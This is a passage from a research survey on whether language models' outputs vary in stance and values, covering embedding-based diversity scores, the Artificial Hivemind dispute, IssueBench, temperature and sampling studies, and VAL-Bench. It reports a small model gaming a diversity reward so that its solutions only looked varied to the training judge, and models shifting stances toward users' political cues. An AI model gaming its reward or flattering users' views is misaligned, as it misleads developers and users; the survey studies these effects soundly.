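The choice of embedding model also determines which differences count. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a software tool by comparing essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With embeddings designed for meaning, the mean distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the models' essays. With embeddings designed for style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the models'. A researcher could report almost no gap or a fourfold gap from the same essays,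 and neither distance measures what the writers concluded.

Averaging distances causes a further problem, because many small differences can give the same average as a few large ones. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based scores on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the richness, evenness and disparity of the topics one at a time. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, ranked the sets less accurately than several alternatives, and the researchers advise against using it. Its performance depended partly on the embedding model. The benchmark varies only topic, so even a better score would have to be tested on stance.

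### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

To judge whether a similarity of 0.8 is high, a researcher needs to know what similarity to expect without the effect in question. Those expected values form the null distribution. A dispute over the best-known claim of uniformity in language models is largely about which null distribution to use.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, researchers sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Average similarities between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while random responses to different prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that models repeat themselves and converge on the same ideas.

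Their main illustration was the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They plotted 50 responses from each of 25 models in two dimensions and described two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. From this they concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

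Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that comparing responses to the same prompt with responses to different prompts is too easy a test. A blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the planet share no topic, vocabulary or format. Answers to a single prompt will be more alike than these two, whether people or models write them.

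They proposed a stricter comparison between responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs among the original study's responses in two ways. For 15 prompts, a language model read the responses and assigned each to one core idea. For 50 prompts, an algorithm clustered the responses by their embeddings.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
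|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language model labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, as originally reported for min-p | – | 61% |

Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore arises because the responses answer the same question. Some convergence remains, since the original pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that it is real. Their own baseline is also imperfect because it comes from model responses. It may include a style that models share, and only human answers to the same prompts could rule that out.

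A second statistic in the original study also lacked a null distribution. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average. That number would be one if each model had its own distinct style of answer, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody has measured what it would be for 25 truly diverse writers.

The disputed time metaphors turned out to vary little. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new responses from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 responses from the original researchers, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. Both sets have one dominant idea and many rare ones, with no second main cluster. Many of the rare ideas came from responses that listed several metaphors. Among the new responses that committed to one metaphor,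 the effective number of ideas was only 1.86. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how repetitive models are in general.

They then tested whether changing the prompt could increase variety without retraining. One prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. They measured the result with effective rank, which applies the formula for an effective number to the directions in which embeddings spread. A set that spreads equally along ten directions has an effective rank of ten. The poet prompt raised the average effective rank within each model from 17.4 to 28.9, an increase of 66%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, but this change was not statistically significant.

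| Measure | Plain prompt | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest idea, as a share of classifiable responses | 48% | 34–35% |
| Commonest idea, as a share of all responses | 39% | 18–20% |
| Responses that the labelling model could not classify | 20% | 39–45% |

The rewordings did reduce reliance on the most common idea. But the number of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled, which makes the fall in that idea's share of all responses look larger than it is. It also leaves the count of ideas uncertain, because an unclassifiable response might contain a new idea or no clear idea. The experiment does show that an embedding score can rise a lot without a detectable rise in the number of ideas.

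A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more limited claims. It describes the figure for different prompts as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline, and presents training as part of the solution, alongside changes to sampling.

Neither study measured stances, so the dispute doesn't settle whether models are pluralistic. The argument about baselines still applies to stances, however. To use embedding similarity as evidence about stance, a researcher would first need to compare answers to the same question and show that similarity differs between pairs that agree and pairs that disagree. In Blair and colleagues' rewritten triplets, the pairs that disagreed often had the higher similarity.

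### Rewarding a model for its diversity score

Errors in a score matter more when developers train a model to raise it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This often narrows the range of answers, so some developers add a reward for diversity.

Lee and colleagues examined a method that rewards a model for both correct solutions and varied text. Before training, 16 correct solutions from a small model contained an average of 2.30 different approaches. Training on correctness alone reduced this to 1.79, and adding the reward for varied text reduced it further, to 1.52. The text did become more varied later in training, but 81% of that gain came from pairs of solutions with the same approach. A reward for varied equations resulted in slightly more approaches than correctness alone in the small model, at 1.88, but fewer in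 a larger one.

The researchers used a language model to count approaches and rewarded the small model directly for the count, but a separate judge found only 1.43 to 1.50 approaches. The small model had learned to produce solutions that looked different to the judge used in training. A measure that works well for evaluation can therefore fail as a reward, so researchers need an independent check after training.

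Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, first trained models on examples that reason through a question of opinion from the viewpoints of several people who disagree. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined accuracy and a composite diversity score. The composite averages eight measures of the text, including vocabulary, distinct n-grams, sentence length, sentence patterns and the use of function words such as "the" and "of". The researchers also reported this composite as their diversity result, but none of its eight measures compares opinions.

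The researchers also measured opinions separately, by counting the different multiple-choice options that appeared in a model's output. The two measures can be compared using their results on a set of questions from international opinion surveys. The composite scores below are averages over four models.

| Stage | Distinct opinions | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with extended reasoning | 1.00 | 84.3 |
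| After examples with several viewpoints | 1.91 | 82.7 |
| After reinforcement learning for accuracy | 1.73 | 88.7 |
| After reinforcement learning for accuracy and diversity | 2.07 | 90.7 |

The examples nearly doubled the number of opinions, but the composite fell slightly. Reinforcement learning for accuracy then raised the composite by six points but reduced the number of opinions. It also reduced the number of opinions on two other sets of questions, about ethics and social bias, even though the composite rose for all four models.

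The last row is the best evidence in favour of the composite. Training with the composite as part of the reward produced the most opinions of any method compared, so encouraging varied text may help a model explore more viewpoints. But most of the increase over the untrained models had already come from the examples with several viewpoints, which the composite alone would not have shown.

Wang and colleagues defend the composite by showing that it agreed closely with diversity ratings from three doctoral-level students (alignment scores of 0.88 to 0.95). Those ratings support it as a measure of how diverse the text seems overall. Validating it as a measure of how diverse the opinions are would require raters to judge how many different positions each output contains.

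## Repeated sampling and varied writing tasks

Researchers can test whether stances vary along with wording by changing the text a great deal and recording the stance each time. In a large-scale test, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) had eight language models write essays, raps, film scripts and other texts about political issues, then classified the stance of every text.

### One issue, a thousand writing tasks

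The researchers extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. Annotators turned each request into a template by replacing the original subject with a placeholder and removing anything that implied a stance, but they kept the user's spelling. One of these templates is a request for a very bad and chaotic rap about the issue, and another is for a spy film. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates, with five responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, so each model wrote 5,000 texts about each neutrally framed issue.

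A classifier gave every text one of six labels. For each label, the last column shows how many of the 212 issues had at least half of their texts by one model, GPT-4o-mini, given that label.

| Label | Content of the text | Issues with this majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1, only pro | Positive aspects only | 12 |
| 2, mostly pro | Positive, with a brief mention of negatives | 55 |
| 3, neutral | Neutral or ambivalent | 69 |
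| 4, mostly con | Negative, with a brief mention of positives | 20 |
| 5, only con | Negative aspects only | 24 |
| Refusal | The model declines to write | 0 |
| No majority | – | 32 |

The labels are fairly reliable. Two researchers labelled 500 responses by hand and disagreed on only 14. The classifier, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.77 against the hand labels on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect match. Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels raised the score to 0.88. The classifier almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one, so most of its errors were about the strength of a stance rather than its direction.

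All eight models had a majority stance on at least 70% of the issues, and GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of 212. "Neutral" counts as a majority stance here and accounts for 69 of the 180. On the other 111, just over half of the 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually took a side without being asked to.

Requiring only half of the texts to share a label is a weak test of uniformity. If one label covers half of the texts and the other five share the rest equally, the issue has a majority stance, yet the effective number of stances is about 4.5 out of a possible 6. But the count is strict in treating "only pro" and "mostly pro" as different stances, so an issue with 40% of its texts in each would have no majority, even though 80% of the texts are favourable.

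Pooling texts from many tasks also affects what we can conclude about repeated sampling. A model that always praised a car ban in raps and always criticised it in essays would have a stance entropy of 1 bit over an equal mix of the two, but 0 bits for any single prompt. Stance entropy over pooled texts is never lower than the average for single prompts, so a model whose stance hardly varies across a thousand tasks must also hardly vary, on average, when it repeats one of them. But if its stance does vary across tasks, the variation may come entirely from differences between the tasks.

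The models also resembled one another. Röttger and colleagues scored the difference between models' distributions over the six labels from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Averaged over all the issues, the largest difference between any two models was 0.02. The clearest exceptions were on Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was less critical than the others. The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* left open whether models converge on stances as well as metaphors, and on these issues they did. Sampling from several of these models instead of one would have added little variety of opinion.

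The models could still argue other positions. When a prompt asked about "capitalism being good" or "capitalism being bad", most texts usually followed the framing. Most of GPT-4o-mini's texts did so on 167 issues with positive framing and 197 with negative framing. The uniform stance is therefore mostly a default that users can override, although stronger defaults were harder to change. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely favourable texts about a neutrally framed issue, the less often it wrote purely unfavourable ones on request (a correlation of −0.65).

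### Newer models

The eight models date from late 2024, and newer ones behave somewhat differently. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) applies a similar method to 107 propositions from Sweden's 2026 election, with the same threshold of half the texts.

| Model | Propositions with a majority stance |
|---|---|
| GPT | 84 (79%) |
| Gemini | 70 (65%) |
| Grok | 59 (55%) |
| Mistral | 53 (50%) |
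| Claude | 52 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 49 (46%) |

GPT was again the most uniform, with most of its texts sharing a stance on 84 propositions. But that stance was neutral on 77 of them, so GPT took a side in most of its texts on only seven. The lower totals for the other models may mean that newer models vary their stances more. But the issues differ from the original ones, and some of the variation may come from the writing tasks.

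No model had a majority against any neutrally framed proposition, even though the propositions point in different political directions. Some of the favourable majorities may therefore come from a habit of writing positively about whatever a prompt proposes, which would reveal little about a model's priorities.

Writing tasks may also exaggerate how one-sided a model is. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on six topics and found that requests for writing assistance produced more polarised responses than two other kinds of request. The paper argues that writing-assistance tests mostly measure compliance with an explicit instruction. This objection applies most to prompts that specify a side. The neutral prompts in IssueBench contain no such instruction, so compliance cannot explain why most texts about an issue leaned the same way. But a request for a speech or a poem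 may still lead a model to take a side it would not take when answering a question.

### Value priorities in long answers

A stance label does not show which values take priority in a text. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tried to measure those priorities in the base and instruction-tuned versions of five small models. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food, and 63 survey questions on topics such as crime and automation.

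The model was prompted for a fixed number of arguments, starting with those that reflected its most preferred values. GPT-4o then identified which values from a list of 301 appeared in each argument. A value ranked high if it tended to appear early in the answers and low if it tended to appear late.

To test whether these rankings stay consistent under random sampling, the researchers drew ten sets of answers at a temperature of 0.9 and computed the rank correlation between each pair of sets. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The rankings were more stable for everyday dilemmas than for survey questions, and generally more stable in instruction-tuned models than in base models. OLMo-7B was inconsistent throughout.

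The rankings depended heavily on the format of the answer. The priorities Nair and Wang inferred from short answers, in which the model only chose between two actions, correlated weakly with those from long answers. Among the long answers, rankings from those with ten and twenty arguments matched each other better than they matched rankings from those with five. A model can therefore repeat its priorities across samples of one prompt and still lack a value profile that holds across formats. Measuring priorities by order may add to the inconsistency, since a model might not follow the instruction to put its preferred values first.

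The study also relates the variety of a model's text to its priorities. For each value, the researchers gathered every argument that invoked it and computed their compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text. The ratio was lower for values the models favoured in their short answers, so the models argued for their preferred values in more varied language.

This result runs against the usual inference, because the model's arguments were richer and more varied for values it favoured. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because favoured values come up in more kinds of dilemma, and arguments about many situations use more words. Nair and Wang note that values expressed across a wide range of scenarios tend to have more diverse arguments.

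Counting the values that an answer mentions can also mislead. The model Qwen2-7B ranked respect and trust above avoiding conflict. When it presented the case for avoiding conflict with a friend, it added that doing so could erode respect and trust. The model mentioned the less favoured value mainly to argue against it.

### Measured effects of temperature

Although a higher temperature can in theory change a model's stance a lot, two experiments from 2024 found small or inconsistent effects.

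Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, asked 500 moral questions at several temperatures. They had a model state the moral rule behind each answer, then used embeddings to score how similar the rules were. Consistency fell as the temperature rose when they repeated the same question five times, but hardly changed when they asked five paraphrases instead. Rewording the question may already have moved the answers about as much as extra randomness could. Embeddings can score opposed statements as similar, so the method may miss some reversals.

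In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) asked GPT-3.5 ten times whether each text was offensive or abusive, and compared the split between "yes" and "no" with the split among human annotators. They also asked the model to estimate the human split directly. The table shows the average total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match, for 101 texts from each dataset.

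| Dataset | Temperature near 0 | 0.8 | 2 | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about Brexit | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Posts on several topics | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The highest temperature gave the best match on two datasets and the worst on the third, but the differences were small. For a few texts, the model's answers had the same entropy as the annotators' but very different shares of "yes" and "no", so Pavlovic and Poesio warn against comparing entropies alone.

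Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) measured ideology by how closely models' answers resembled ideological reference texts. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, they gave models articles about COVID-19 treatments and varied the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. The resemblance was strongest at moderate temperatures, but it can come from shared vocabulary, so the result does not establish that the models' stances changed.

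### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Repeated sampling can miss information that a model has about disagreement. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time. It answered "A" in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it answered "B" every time, so it was using the instruction but treating it as a request for the likelier answer. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single response, it gave the right percentages.

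Raising the temperature could not fix this, because GPT-4o gave its preferred answer odds of more than two million to one. Turning those odds into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the software allows at most 2.

The researchers then tested real opinions, using 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They gave GPT-4o 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and collected one answer from each persona to each question. To see how much chance mattered, they repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. The model gave the same answer every time for 57 of these combinations.

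| Method | Average distance from the survey results |
|---|---|
| One answer from each persona | 0.46 |
| The same, with personas matched to the actual respondents | 0.48 |
| One answer from each persona, with varied question wording and option order | 0.36 |
| One description of the whole distribution | 0.22 |

A distance of 0.46 means that 46% of the answers would have to change to match the survey. Having the model describe the distribution more than halved the error. Uniform samples are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about other views. But a list of percentages does not show that a model can explain each view in a way its holders would accept.

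In Pavlovic and Poesio's experiment, direct estimates were less accurate than sampling. The type of question may explain much of the difference between studies. Their annotators agreed unanimously on 42% to 86% of the texts, depending on the dataset, and sampling did better than direct estimates mainly on those texts. A model that repeats one answer does well when people agree, but it misses much of the distribution on survey questions, which often divide people. The studies also used different models.

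Jang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence in favour of adding entropy. Varying the question wording and the order of the options made each persona's answers more varied and reduced the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36. On 20 questions where they measured both entropy and distance, larger increases in entropy went with larger reductions in distance (a correlation of 0.73). Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt had almost no effect on entropy or distance.

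The researchers acknowledge that when a model starts with almost no variation, nearly any added variation will bring it closer to a divided population. To test whether the added variation was more than noise, they compared the gap between Democratic and Republican personas with the real gap between the parties. The two gaps had the same direction on 16 of 25 questions (64%) before the change and 19 (76%) after it. This gain of three questions is encouraging but weak evidence that the new variation follows real disagreements.

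Newer models had the same problem to different degrees. When told to produce a 70–30 split, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one answer every time, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 gave one answer 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 77% of the time, which is fairly close to the target. Across five target distributions and five newer models, repeated sampling missed the target by more than 0.2 in 21 of 25 cases, while lists of 20 answers never missed by more than 0.05. The claim that models "cannot" match a target distribution through repeated sampling therefore doesn't hold for every model and task, but repeated answers remain an unreliable guide to what a model can describe.

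### Reasoning in several languages

The multilingual experiment by Xu and Zhang is the clearest reported case of output diversity and value diversity rising together. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu and Zhang started this reasoning with a short phrase in another language, such as Hebrew or Swedish, and the model usually continued in that language. They then had it answer in English. They compared 15 answers reasoned in English with 15 answers each reasoned in a different language.

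One study measured output diversity on sets of 100 open-ended questions. A trained classifier labeled pairs of answers as functionally equivalent or not, and the score was the share of distinct answers. On one set, mixing languages raised the score from 29% to 44% for Qwen3-8B and by about 12 to 14 points for the other three models. The classifier is designed to ignore rewording, so these gains are evidence of more varied content.

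They measured cultural values separately, by scoring the entropy of answers to 282 World Values Survey questions from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in English | 40.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| English, with a request for a novel answer | 52.7 | 38.0 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Question translated into different languages | 52.0 | 45.1 | 46.1 | 67.2 |
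| Reasoning in different languages | 59.0 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 73.3 |

Mixing the languages of reasoning raised the score by 10 to 21 points, far more than raising the temperature did. Scores also rose on a set of questions about everyday life around the world, in which each answer option belongs to one or more countries. A higher score on these questions means that the answers were spread more evenly across countries, which supports the claim of broader cultural coverage, but in knowledge rather than values.

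The evidence about values is weaker, because picking options at random would also raise this score. Asking for a novel answer (second row of the table) gives a model no new information about what people value, yet it raised every model's score, and it raised Qwen3-32B's score more than mixing languages did. The experiment also measured text and values on different questions, so it does not show that the prompts that produced the most varied text also produced the most varied values.

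Some of the improvement may still be real. The results from Jang and colleagues suggest that extra variation can bring a model whose answers barely vary closer to a divided public. A direct test would compare answers reasoned in Swedish with the survey answers of people in Sweden, and do the same for the other languages. If each language moved the model's answers toward those of its own speakers, the added entropy would represent real differences in values.

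### When a single stance is correct

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation in a model's answers is good or bad depends on their purpose. Answers should be consistent when the purpose is factual accuracy or safety, but uniform answers are a failure when it is creative work or the fair representation of different people. One question can involve several purposes. For example, someone who asks how to manage chronic pain needs consistent facts and safe doses, but also a range of treatments.

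Röttger and colleagues found that 25 of their 212 issues concern crime or hateful ideology, including domestic violence and racism. GPT-4o-mini wrote about domestic violence in almost uniformly negative terms, and they consider that consistency desirable. If its stances varied more, some texts would present domestic violence favourably, and a diversity score that rewarded this change would count less safe output as more pluralistic.

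A single stance needs more justification on contested issues. GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral about the ethics of abortion, but consistently favourable about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which also divide the US public. Models can be more one-sided than the group they most resemble. On a website where volunteers vote on political questions, opponents of the death penalty led by only four percentage points among Democratic voters. In the texts of the four models compared, opposition led by 47 to 51 points. This uniformity would be a defect if a developer said that these models represented Democratic voters.

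A developer might reply that the models are meant to follow principles rather than polls. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to be fair and kind, not because Democrats support it. The developer could then defend the stance as right while admitting that the model does not represent people who disagree.

Making stances vary at random is not an obvious remedy either. A person who asks for a blog post about the death penalty usually reads only one. If a model picked stances at random to match public opinion, some users would get a case for the death penalty and others a case against it, without having asked for either. A neutral text that sets out both cases may serve each of them better, but a text can also be labeled neutral because it says very little. And if most texts lean the same way, they may push millions of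 users in the same direction. The choice between a balanced default and a varied one depends on whether the aim is to inform each reader or to reproduce the spread of public opinion across all readers.

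## Telling differing values from noise and from following the user's cues

Grouping answers by stance keeps a researcher from mistaking varied wording for varied opinion, but the result is still easy to misread. If a model supports the car ban in 60 of 100 answers and opposes it in the other 40, its stance does vary, and the split may match the split among the city's residents. But chance or the wording of the prompts could produce the same split without any difference in values.

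### Three explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is that the answers draw on different value profiles. Some prioritize children's health and others prioritize the freedom to drive, and the same priorities would shape answers to related questions, such as whether to raise parking charges.

Another is random instability, where the stance depends on chance or on irrelevant details, such as which option comes first in a list.

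The remaining explanation is that the model follows cues about what the user thinks and shifts its answers toward that view, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A user who asks about "drivers poisoning our children" may get a different answer from one who asks about "forcing families out of their cars".

These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Differing value profiles | Random instability | Following cues |
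|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | The split stays about the same | The split may shift, in no consistent direction | The split stays about the same |
| Options in a new order | Answers stick to the same option | Answers may stick to the same place in the list | Answers stick to the same option |
| Loaded wording | Little change | Any change is unrelated to the side the wording favours | Answers move toward the side the wording favours |
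| Counterargument | Answers change if the argument bears on their priorities | Irrelevant text changes answers about as often | Answers move toward the argument's side, even if the argument is weak |

The paraphrase test cannot rule out one kind of noise. A model that in effect tosses a weighted coin would split its answers 60–40 however the researcher phrased the question. A stable split is therefore consistent with differing values but does not establish them. To establish them, the researcher would need evidence that answers to one question predict answers to others.

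### Changes that should not matter

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about instability. Researchers had been using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option, to place models on a political map. The paper introduced the propositions in ten slightly different ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral 7B's answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 14 propositions, and GPT-3.5's on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The temperature was zero, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

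Some of the instability was systematic. When the team replaced the multiple-choice format with requests for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any. Random instability would cause switches in both directions, so at least one format must have pushed the answers toward one side.

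Newer models had similar problems. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries' answers, so a change of format could look like a difference between cultures.

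Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared noise with the differences between models. They gave twelve models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of cultural values. For each model and question, they calculated

(spread over repeated samples + spread over reworded instructions) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1, which means that noise exceeded the differences the test is supposed to measure. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

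The ratio would be high even for steady models if all twelve had the same values, because the spread between them would be tiny. The result is therefore good evidence against ranking these models by culture, but weaker evidence that any one of them lacks stable values.

Collecting more answers does not solve the problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging reduces the noise from repeated samples and prompt variants, but not the effect of a design choice that stays the same. A thousand answers to a multiple-choice question with its options in one order may give a precise estimate of a stance that would change if the researcher reversed the order.

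### Loaded words and built-in assumptions

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers move toward the side a prompt hints at. They gave ten models questions on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one experiment they swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and kept the rest of the question the same. In another, they built opposing assumptions into the prompts, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The models answered each prompt five times, in both multiple-choice and free-text formats.

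On a five-point stance scale, the average gap between opposing versions of a prompt was 0.74 points for loaded terms and 1.14 points for built-in assumptions, whereas random instability would leave an average gap near zero. Answers moved toward the side the prompt favoured in all 40 combinations of model, format and experiment, and 38 of those effects remained statistically significant in a stricter analysis that accounted for similarities within topics.

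Most of these shifts changed the strength of a stance without reversing it. Swapping terms reversed the stance in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its stance in 20.9% of pairs in the multiple-choice format, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

Loaded terms are a cleaner test of cue-following than prompts that add information. A person with fixed values might reasonably favour tighter immigration rules after hearing that public services are overstretched, and looser rules after hearing that migrants help the economy. The 1.14-point gap may include sensible responses to new information. In the multiple-choice version, models also rated different statements instead of answering one question. Loaded terms are not perfectly equivalent either, since "illegal" makes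 a claim about the law.

The strongest evidence that models follow the user's cues comes from a further experiment that added descriptions of the user and left the question unchanged. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest gap, and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, the largest. The user's race, gender, age and education had small, inconsistent effects. A user's politics are not an argument for or against a policy, so a model answering from its own priorities would have no reason to change its stance.

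Cue-following can also produce a high score for distributional pluralism. Suppose every resident asks about the car ban in their own loaded terms and the model agrees with each of them. Its answers across the city would match the residents' views exactly, yet nobody would have heard an opposing view. A researcher would need to sample answers to the same neutral question to detect this.

Steerable pluralism requires a model to adopt a perspective when asked, but a user who writes "illegal immigrants" has not necessarily asked for a one-sided answer.

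### When the test supplies the stance

Writing a neutral question is harder than it sounds. *Templated or fully synthetic?* compares templates like IssueBench's with synthetic prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from scratch, using real users' messages as examples. GPT-5.4 mini answered both kinds, and three other models scored its stance from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral.

Across 18 combinations of topic and task, all with prompts meant to be neutral, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 points for templates and 0.07 for synthetic prompts. The differences were largest for climate change and the war in Ukraine, which together accounted for 85% of the total. Answers to requests for information about climate change leaned toward urgent action by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 with synthetic prompts. The topic phrase in the templates was "the climate change and the appropriate policy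 response", which implies that a policy response is needed.

The synthetic prompts may have led to more cautious answers, so this does not prove that they revealed the model's true stance. But if a lean largely disappears when the prompt changes, as it did for writing requests about climate change (from 1.56 points to 0.06), the researcher cannot attribute all of it to the model. IssueBench's stable stances across a thousand writing tasks may partly reflect a similar effect, because every template about an issue contains the same topic phrase. However, IssueBench's phrases differ from those in this comparison, so the effect could be much smaller.

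The answer options can also create a stance. Earlier researchers made GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries and concluded that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced this general pattern with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison. This shows that the earlier ranking depended on forcing a choice. GPT-4o may still have a leaning, since training may have taught it to avoid such comparisons.

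A model can both have a stable lean and follow cues. GPT-5.4 mini accommodated users mainly when they shared its lean. In answers to questions seeking information or opinions, it moved 0.78 to 1.62 points toward users who favoured immigration, but stayed close to neutral for users who wanted to restrict immigration. A model that only followed cues would have moved about equally far in both directions.

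### Counterarguments and opposite framings

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, then asked again using different prompting methods. For each method, they used three wordings and took the majority stance. The stance stayed the same across methods in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%).

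The table shows how often three of the methods changed a stance. Mistral-7B changed most often, so the last column leaves it out.

| Change to the prompt | All nine models (of 216) | Without Mistral-7B (of 192) |
|---|---|---|
| Short argument for the opposing side | 45 | 31 |
| Short argument for each side | 37 | 29 |
| Question reversed | 27 | 19 |

If models simply deferred to the user's argument, one opposing argument should change far more stances than a balanced pair. It did for Mistral-7B, with 14 changes against 8, but the totals for the other eight models were almost the same. Much of the change therefore seems to come from asking differently, not from deferring to the argument. Some prompts also changed the question itself, such as from "Who owns Crimea?" to "Who should own Crimea?", and a consistent person could answer the two differently.

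Some of the reversals concern facts rather than values. GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in 2010, but after a short counterargument it answered that they were not. The claim is about what caused an event, so the reversal does not show a change in priorities.

A steady stance does not prove that a model has values. DeepSeek supported China's government on Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands under every method the researchers used. A value profile could explain this, but so could training that fixed the answers on a few sensitive topics.

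*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests consistency on a larger scale, with about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on controversies described in Wikipedia. For example, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other asks why it believes they are a beneficial part of economic development. Another model then scores how far the two answers agree, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

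This score includes pairs with refusals. A pair scores 100 if the model refuses both prompts and 50 if it refuses only one, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score without expressing any values. The last column shows each model's average on the pairs without refusals, calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Consistency score | Refused both | Refused one | Score without refusals |
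|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 15.1% | 30.4% | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 57.4 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 57.5 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 24.5 |
| GLM-4.5 Air, before alignment training | 7.4 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.3 |

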